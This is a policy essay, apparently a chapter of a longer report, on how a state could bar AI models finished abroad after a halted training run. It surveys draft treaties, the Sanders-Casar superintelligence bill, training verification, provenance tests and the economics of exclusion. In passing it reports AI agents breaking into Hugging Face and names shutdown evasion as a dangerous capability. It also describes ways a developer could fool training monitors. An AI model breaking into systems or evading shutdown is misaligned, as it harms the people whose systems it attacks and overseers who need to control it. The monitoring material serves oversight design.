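Some researchers think licensing is too weak because they expect that nobody could control an AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that holds this view, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors runs above 10^22. Members would also register groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, far below the threshold of 750 in the American rule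 of November 2026. The paper describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

Under the draft, members would not supply AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement without the coalition's approval. Members could act against any country, whether or not it had joined, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, members could sabotage the project by hacking it, or destroy its data centre by force.

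Closing a market plays a small part in this plan, because a sales ban is a poor defence against a system that might cause a disaster before anyone sold it. A trade sanction could still make a government reconsider while a training run was under way. The last step, an attack on a data centre in State B, is far more radical than any measure in the earlier cases. Under the *Lotus* judgment, the attack would need a rule that permitted it. Members could consent in advance by signing, but State B would not have signed. The attackers would need Security Council authorisation or a claim of self-defence against a danger that State B might deny existed.

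*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. It takes some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which restrict trade with outsiders. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Since 2000, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not been allowed to trade certain dangerous chemicals with non-members.

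The chemical ban is the closer precedent for a closed market, but it covers identifiable substances that a laboratory can test. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip, so the Californian draft relies much more on controlling chips than on recognising forbidden models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a national version of such a ban on 3 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sanders's Senate office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises the bill. No person or entity could develop or deploy superintelligence, which the sponsors define in two ways:

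- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
- a system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

Development of "advanced AI" would also stop until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown. People who broke or evaded the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the business.

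The sponsors' summary gives no computation threshold. A threshold is crude, but a developer can calculate in advance whether a run will cross it. Under a capabilities test, a developer may learn only after training the model that it has committed a crime. The sponsors have also described the ban inconsistently. In the press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban extends to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. In the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of those abilities, which implies that such a system could continue to exist.

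The summary doesn't mention imports or sales, but its ban on deployment would seem to cover a superintelligent system trained in State B and used in America, since the ban isn't limited to American-made systems. It would also cover internal deployment in America, which a rule about sales would miss. If an American bank ran a forbidden foreign model, prosecutors could charge the bank. The agency could order copies destroyed in the United States but not in State B.

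The words "no person or entity" have no geographical limit, but without clearer wording, the presumption against applying American statutes abroad would probably confine them to the United States. For training elsewhere, the sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. This suggests that they expected to stop foreign projects through diplomacy and restrictions on chip exports.

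The temporary pause has a larger gap because, according to the summary, it covers only development. While American companies waited for the new agency, a company in the Emirates could train a better model, short of superintelligence, and sell it in the United States. Unless the final text prevented this, the pause would give developers a reason to move abroad. Congress could close the gap by barring from the U.S. market any advanced model trained after the pause began, wherever it was trained, until the agency had reviewed it. This process-based condition would apply equally to American and foreign developers.

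Sanders had already tried to restrict the supply of computing power. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 4214*. An export ban could slow a training run in State B in a way that an American sales ban could not, but only if the developer still needed American chips.

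The sponsors described the superintelligence bill as "forthcoming" when they announced it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill had. The November elections left them little time to pass it before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it lapses, and they would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

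## What the cases mean for a model from a halted training run

The table answers the five questions for each rule. The last row is a proposal that no government has adopted.

| Rule | Trigger | What somebody must prove | Who must prove it | Sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply of a model in the Union | Complete training records; a serious risk, if the Commission wants to act on one | Provider for the records, Commission for the risk | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, withdrawal | Most large Western developers signed the voluntary code |
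| US rules on Kaspersky and connected cars | Sale in the US | A Russian or Chinese tie | Government against Kaspersky; carmakers certify their own parts | Ban, civil and criminal penalties | Kaspersky offered safeguards, which the US rejected |
| EU charge on flights | Landing or take-off | Fuel burned | Airline | Allowances, €100 per missing tonne | China and the US resisted, and the EU retreated |
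| EU cosmetics ban | Sale | Safety, without relying on animal tests | Seller | Withdrawal, fine | Few recorded breaches; tests for other markets continue |
| California pork law | Sale | Cruel confinement, and a seller who should have known | State | $1,000 fine, up to 180 days in jail | Producers sued and lost |
| US shrimp ban | Import | Comparable protection of turtles | Exporting country or shipper | Refusal of entry | WTO case, then a fairer procedure |
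| EU deforestation regulation | Sale or export | No clearing since 2020, and legal production | Importer | Fines, confiscation | Protests and two postponements |
| US Lacey Act | Trade in the wood | Breach of the law where the tree grew | Government | Fines, prison, confiscation | Probably fewer illegal imports, little change worldwide |
| EU carbon border charge | Import | Emissions from production | Importer, who otherwise pays a default | Charge | A carbon market in Türkiye |
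| US Xinjiang law | Import | No link to Xinjiang, or no forced labour | Importer | Refusal of entry | Separate supply chains |
| US audit law | Trading in a company's shares | Whether inspectors can fully examine its auditor | US audit board | Trading ban | China opened the files |
| AI certification plan | Import or sale of AI | Certification of every country in the supply chain | Exporting country | Exclusion from all members' markets | Untried |

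Each of these rules works through somebody within the state's reach, such as an importer, an airline or a stock exchange, and leaves producers free to supply other markets. The rules differ most in what happens when evidence is missing. Wood without papers can enter the United States unless prosecutors prove that it was illegal. Importers pay a higher charge on steel without emissions data, and cotton without papers cannot enter.

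The two laws also differ in what the foreign government must do to satisfy them. China could satisfy the audit law by granting access, but it would have had to abandon a policy to satisfy the Xinjiang law. State B is more likely to let inspectors look at a training run than to shut down the data centre. State A will therefore get more cooperation if an inspection is enough for the developer to enter its market.

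### A draft rule

Suppose State A stopped a run on safety grounds and the developer finished it in State B. In plain words, State A's rule could read as follows.

1. **Trigger.** Nobody may sell, host, list or commercially use in State A a model trained with more than 10^25 operations if its training continued or repeated a halted run.
2. **Burden of proof.** Before offering a model of that size, the seller declares where, when and on which chips the developer trained it, and from which checkpoint. If the regulator has reasonable grounds to link the model to a halted run, the seller must show that a link is unlikely.
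3. **Missing evidence.** If the records are missing and a halt order names the developer or a connected company, the regulator treats the model as a product of the halted run. Any other model without records may enter once it passes independent safety tests.
4. **Equivalent oversight.** The bar ends if the developer shows that its safeguards in State B were as effective as those State A had required. Inspectors whom both states accept must have checked them. The bar also ends if State A lifts its order.
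5. **Sanction.** The model leaves the market. A developer that lies about its origin also loses access for its other models and pays a fine based on worldwide revenue. A host or app store pays only if it knew, or should have known, what it was offering.

The trigger is an act in State A because courts relied on a local act when they rejected extraterritoriality challenges to the European charge on flights and the Californian pork law. It includes commercial use because a rule limited to sales would miss a bank that downloads the model and runs it privately. It excludes goods merely designed with the model's help because covering them would be unworkable, as the members of the ozone treaty found with a similar category of goods.

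The declaration is modeled on the one that American carmakers file about their software. The seller has to meet the ordinary civil standard of proof rather than the stricter one in the Xinjiang law. The rules for missing evidence borrow from two cases. A presumption of guilt is reasonable against a developer that State A has already ordered to stop. For other developers, it is enough to require extra testing by default, like the default values for steel.

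The credit for equivalent oversight follows the revised American shrimp rules. State A could defend dropping the credit only if it also banned such training at home.

The lighter treatment of hosts follows the Lacey Act, which sets penalties according to what the importer knew. The shrimp and timber cases also show the need to publish halt orders, give reasons for them, and allow appeals.

"Repeated" is the hardest word in the rule to apply, because a developer that restarts in State B will change something, if only to fix faults, and someone has to decide when the changes make it a different run. One workable test is to count the new run as a repeat if it has the same design, uses most of the same data, and still lacks the safeguard whose absence led to the halt.

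### What a developer can prove about its own training

Signed records are the easiest evidence to provide. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists facts that a developer can sign and link to a particular model file, including the versions of the data and code, the type of chip, and the start and end times of the run. The link is a hash, a short string calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. A seller therefore can't show the regulator one model's records and supply another model. But a signature only proves who made the statement, so a developer can still sign a false start date. The list also omits the data centre's location, which State A would have to add.

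A developer that also keeps the intermediate steps of its run can offer stronger proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a method in which the developer gives an auditor a transcript of the training data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether the transcript is genuine. This can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. But the auditor sees the weights and the data, which few developers would show to a foreign government. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a partial remedy, in which the developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript and both sides later check the contents on a computer cluster that they trust.

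A training transcript can misstate which data the developer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can replace examples in a transcript with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which appeared a few months later, claimed to counter every published attack on such transcripts. A false record of the data would matter a lot in a copyright dispute but less here, because State A mainly wants to know where and when the run started.

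For that purpose, State A can demand the hash of the latest checkpoint and a sealed copy when it orders a halt. If the developer later produces a transcript that passes through that checkpoint, the new model clearly derives from the halted run. If the transcript instead begins from random weights, and the developer filed hashes with a neutral party throughout the run, the developer has good evidence of a fresh start. The filed hashes show that the computation took place by a certain date, though not in which country.

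*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that collects evidence while a model trains. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the records in a signed chain, and repeats a random sample of updates to check them. If it repeats 1% of the updates and 100 are false, the probability that it misses all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If 1,000 are false, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

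Sampling 1% of updates is suited to catching many small violations, such as the use of undeclared training data, but a developer with a halted checkpoint might need only one. It could start from random weights, as declared, then swap in the checkpoint and record the swap as a single update, which the sample would miss 99% of the time. A regulator that relied on this method would also need to check for sudden jumps in the weights.

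Liu and Sharma tested their program on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and it slowed training by at most 19%. Their practical version, which they built for academics competing on a public leaderboard, assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines. That assumption is reasonable for those academics but much less safe for a company with billions of dollars at stake.

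Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to show anyone the weights, because they convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models, but it proves properties of a finished checkpoint, such as its performance on a given measure, and State A needs to know the checkpoint's history. *zkLLMPoT* describes the early practical proofs of training itself as largely restricted to demonstration models, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also presents this work as prototypes. State A can't yet expect anyone to supply a proof of training for a frontier model.

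### What an outside monitor can detect

An electricity meter can reveal training without the developer's help. During a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a supply-line meter that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did nothing to hide them, and it gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows without training. At that rate, a data centre that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so a regulator would have to judge a day's readings together.

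They then tried eight ways of disguising a run. Only sharply varying the amount of work in each step did much to hide it from the meter. In its strongest form, this method hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but a day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, the disguised run also needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. If that held for a large model, a 100-day run would take about 193 days on the same chips.

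These rates are provisional because the power data came from a model, not a real data centre. The meter also detects a rhythm that some ordinary work can produce, and it can't identify which model the chips are training. State A could still use it to catch a false declaration. If a developer says that a data centre only answered customers' questions all summer, and the meter shows months of training, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. But somebody has to install the meter before the run, with the consent of State B or the operator.

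*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic on a data centre's outside connections. Inspectors could later replay the declared work and check it against the recorded traffic, though the design does not cover the replay. The device should also detect a checkpoint sent over the network from State A, but not one that an employee carries in on a drive. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the speed of the links between chips, so that the chips could run models for customers but not train large ones.

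These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how states could police an agreement, acknowledges that such checks can't rule out training in secret data centres.

State A is in a better position than these limits suggest, because it usually knows the developer's name and the date of its own order. If that developer offers a much stronger model five months later, State A can ask the developer to account for the large amount of computation involved. This is harder when the model is offered under another company's name.

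### When a derived model is itself barred

Companies routinely change models before selling them. A workable rule could treat the common methods differently:

- Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, and quantisation stores the weights in less precise numbers. The rule should bar the result of either, because it still carries computation from the halted run.
- Merging combines the weights of several models. The rule should bar the result if any of them is barred, since whoever did the merging chose the ingredients.
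- Distillation trains one model on another's answers. The new weights contain nothing from the halted run, so the rule should bar the result only if the developer knowingly used a barred model as the teacher.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) similarly counts a model as derived if it was made by further training or quantising another model, but not if it was trained independently from scratch.

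State A should lift the bar on a model through the equivalent oversight provision, because that provision depends on what made the run dangerous. If State A instead lifted the bar after enough extra training, perhaps by borrowing the one-third test that EU guidelines use to decide who is responsible for a modified model, a rich developer could escape the bar by paying for more computation.

A rule on distillation needs to test what the developer knew, because a test of quantity would fail. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 40,000 passages of 512 tokens, written by a model with a hidden statistical pattern in its wording. The student picked up the pattern, although the passages totaled only about 20 million tokens, less than one part in 700,000 of the more than 15 trillion on which Meta had trained Llama 3. A knowledge test also protects a developer whose web data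 happens to include text that a barred model wrote.

If State A bars a model because the finished product is dangerous, it can test the student model for the same danger. Whether the student was derived from the halted run matters only if State A wants to deny the developer any gain from that run.

Several tests now look for a model's ancestry in its behaviour, but a regulator would have to fill gaps in their evidence. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) plants a fingerprint in a model and later looks for it with ordinary questions. It found the fingerprint in all 57 trials on altered or attacked models, and could also find it after distillation. It raised no false alarm on three unmarked models, but three is too few to measure the false alarm rate, since a test that wrongly accused a quarter of innocent models would still clear all three 42% of the time. The developer also has to plant the fingerprint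 in advance, and a developer who meant to defy State A would not do so.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) needs no such preparation and aims to give its answers statistical guarantees. *Stemma* (2026) tests models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters after a wide range of changes, including merging and distillation, and measures how well its scores rank related pairs above unrelated ones. A regulator would still have to choose the score at which a model counts as related. These tests concern finished models, and a checkpoint that is trained for months more in State B may change far more.

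According to *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), tests that look for particular training examples fail when a trainer hides the source, for instance by using distillation to transfer what one model has learned to another. Distinctive words still remained in the outputs, and the paper bases its own audit on such overall patterns.

For now, an ancestry test is good enough to give a regulator reasonable grounds for suspicion, but not to justify a ban by itself. Once the regulator has those grounds, the draft rule requires the seller to produce its records.

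### What exclusion would cost a developer

The bar deters a developer only if the developer expects to lose more by finishing the run than it gains. Anthropic is a useful example because its filings for a planned stock-market listing contain figures that other developers keep private. Its revenue run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $47 billion in May 2026. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

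If State A accounted for 20% of the company's sales, excluding the whole company would have cost the company $9.4 billion a year at the May rate and would cost it $16.2 billion at the October rate. Exclusion by a coalition with 60% of sales would raise the October figure to $48.6 billion.

A fine is much smaller. At 3% of revenue, it comes to $1.4 billion at the May rate and $2.4 billion at the October rate, but the AI Act bases the limit on turnover in the previous financial year. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, so the limit for a fine in 2026 is about $140 million. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, the limit for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

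The assumed shares also need correcting. Reuters reports that the United States provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so a coalition could reach 60% only if the United States joined it. An American bar alone would have more force than a bar by all other countries combined. The shares may have shifted since, as revenue has grown many times over.

These sums still leave out what the developer gains by finishing. Suppose the new model would raise the developer's revenue by a proportion *g*, and the closed market provides a share *s* of its present revenue. If the developer finishes the run and loses that whole market, its revenue will be (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) times what it is now. Ignoring costs, it is better off finishing if *g* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*).

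| Closed market | Share of sales | Revenue lost at $81 billion a year | Rise in revenue that makes defiance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large market (assumed) | 20% | $16.2 billion | more than 25% |
| Everywhere outside the US | about 35% | $28.4 billion | more than 54% |
| Coalition (assumed) | 60% | $48.6 billion | more than 150% |
| The US alone | about 65% | $52.7 billion | more than 186% |

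A 25% rise is small in this industry. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% in October. If new models accounted for half of growth at that rate, a developer that released none for four months would forgo a rise of about 31%. The threat of losing a single market with a fifth of its sales would probably not deter a developer, but the threat of losing the American market, or a coalition of markets that included it, probably would.

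The table assumes that State A shuts out the whole company. Under the draft rule, an honest developer loses only the sales of the barred model and can keep selling its older ones in State A. Its revenue becomes 1 + *g*(1 − *s*) times what it was, which is always more than before. With a rise of 50% and a closed market of 20%, the developer would gain $32.4 billion a year instead of $40.5 billion. A bar on one model therefore reduces the reward for finishing, but finishing leads to a loss only if the rest of the run costs more than the remaining reward.

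State A could get the deterrent shown in the table by excluding every product of a developer that finishes a halted run, as the United States did with Kaspersky. But it would then be refusing models it has no reason to think unsafe, which is much harder to defend as a necessary safety measure and looks more like punishment for conduct in State B.

Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because the company no longer pays to serve those customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Because part of that went on training, each dollar of lost sales reduces profit by at least 45 cents, ignoring sales fees. Exclusion from a 20% market would then reduce annual profit by at least $7.3 billion.

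Fixed commitments make exclusion from a market more damaging, but they also give a company a strong reason to finish a model, because it has to pay for the chips anyway. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September, mostly for computing. Without a fifth of its October run rate, it would bring in $64.8 billion, less than it has to pay. It could absorb the loss for a while, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that it had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June.

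A few large companies would make the bar easier for State A to enforce. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resold access that brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). A regulator could give all three a list of barred models. Muppidi and Hirsch add that five customers provide about a quarter of revenue. If a customer of that size operates in State A and elsewhere and wants one model for all its offices, it may drop the barred model everywhere. The developer would then lose more than State A's share of its revenue.

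### A state project and an open-weight developer

By the same calculation, the bar would put almost no pressure on a government. Suppose State B spends $20 billion on finishing the run for its ministries and armed forces, and the model earns $500 million a year from customers abroad. If State A provides 20% of those sales, the bar costs State B $100 million a year, or 0.5% of what it spent. A coalition that provides 60% would raise this to 1.5%. State A would have to put pressure on something else that State B values. The certification plan would put pressure on all of State B's AI companies, including those with no part in the run, and State B might retaliate against State A's companies.

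For an open-weight developer, the result depends on how it earns money. A developer that gives away the weights and sells hosted access might earn $1 billion a year, of which a 20% market provides $200 million. Losing that revenue would hurt, although businesses in State A could still download and run the model unless they feared a penalty themselves. A company that funds its open models with advertising would lose almost nothing, because it never charged for them. State A would have to exclude its advertising business to have any leverage, which is the same disproportionate step as excluding a commercial developer's safe models.

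The bar can still keep an open model out of commercial products in State A. But if State A fears that somebody will misuse the model, the bar is least likely to reach the people State A most wants to stop.

### When State A should announce the rule

A market-access condition can deny a developer revenue and make it disclose how it trained a model it wants to sell. It doesn't stop training in State B, and State A has nothing to refuse until someone offers a product. It also doesn't prevent internal deployment abroad, which even the EU AI Act reaches only through a link to Europe. That gap is growing as developers get more value from models before they have any customers. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026.

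The case for announcing the rule early is that it deters a developer less once most of the money has been spent. Suppose that a run costs $2 billion and would earn $2.2 billion across all markets, after the cost of serving customers. Barring the model from a market that provides 20% of those earnings would reduce them to $1.76 billion. If the developer knew this before starting, it would expect to lose $240 million and would probably not begin. If it learned this when the run was four-fifths complete, it would have only $400 million left to spend and would still gain by finishing.

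If State A had a rule in force, it would matter to investors too. Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. A developer planning to list its shares would have to consider disclosing the risk of losing the State A market, and lenders could ask for better terms before financing a training run whose model might never be saleable there.

Early notice also lets developers collect the evidence during training. Nobody can add a signed chain of updates, a set of filed hashes or a power meter to a run that has already finished. A developer that learned of the rule only afterwards could truthfully say it had no reason to keep such records.

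The example also shows that barring a single model is a weak deterrent. If the run would earn $5 billion without the bar and $4 billion with it, the developer goes ahead at any stage. The bar would stop only projects close to breaking even, and the most capable models, which worry governments most, are likely to be the most profitable.

A more basic objection is that the danger may arise before any sale, as it did when an internal research model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A ban on selling that model would not have prevented the break-in.

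An early announcement can make things worse, because the draft rule applies only to runs that State A has halted. A developer that reads the rule carefully will start its run in State B, where State A can't issue a binding order, demand a checkpoint's hash or seal a copy. State A could close this gap with a general standard for safeguards, modelled on the deforestation regulation. A halt order would then be strong evidence that a run lacked the safeguards, but the rule would no longer require one. State A would have to publish the standard before the next large run begins, which leaves it less time than an order against a single company would.
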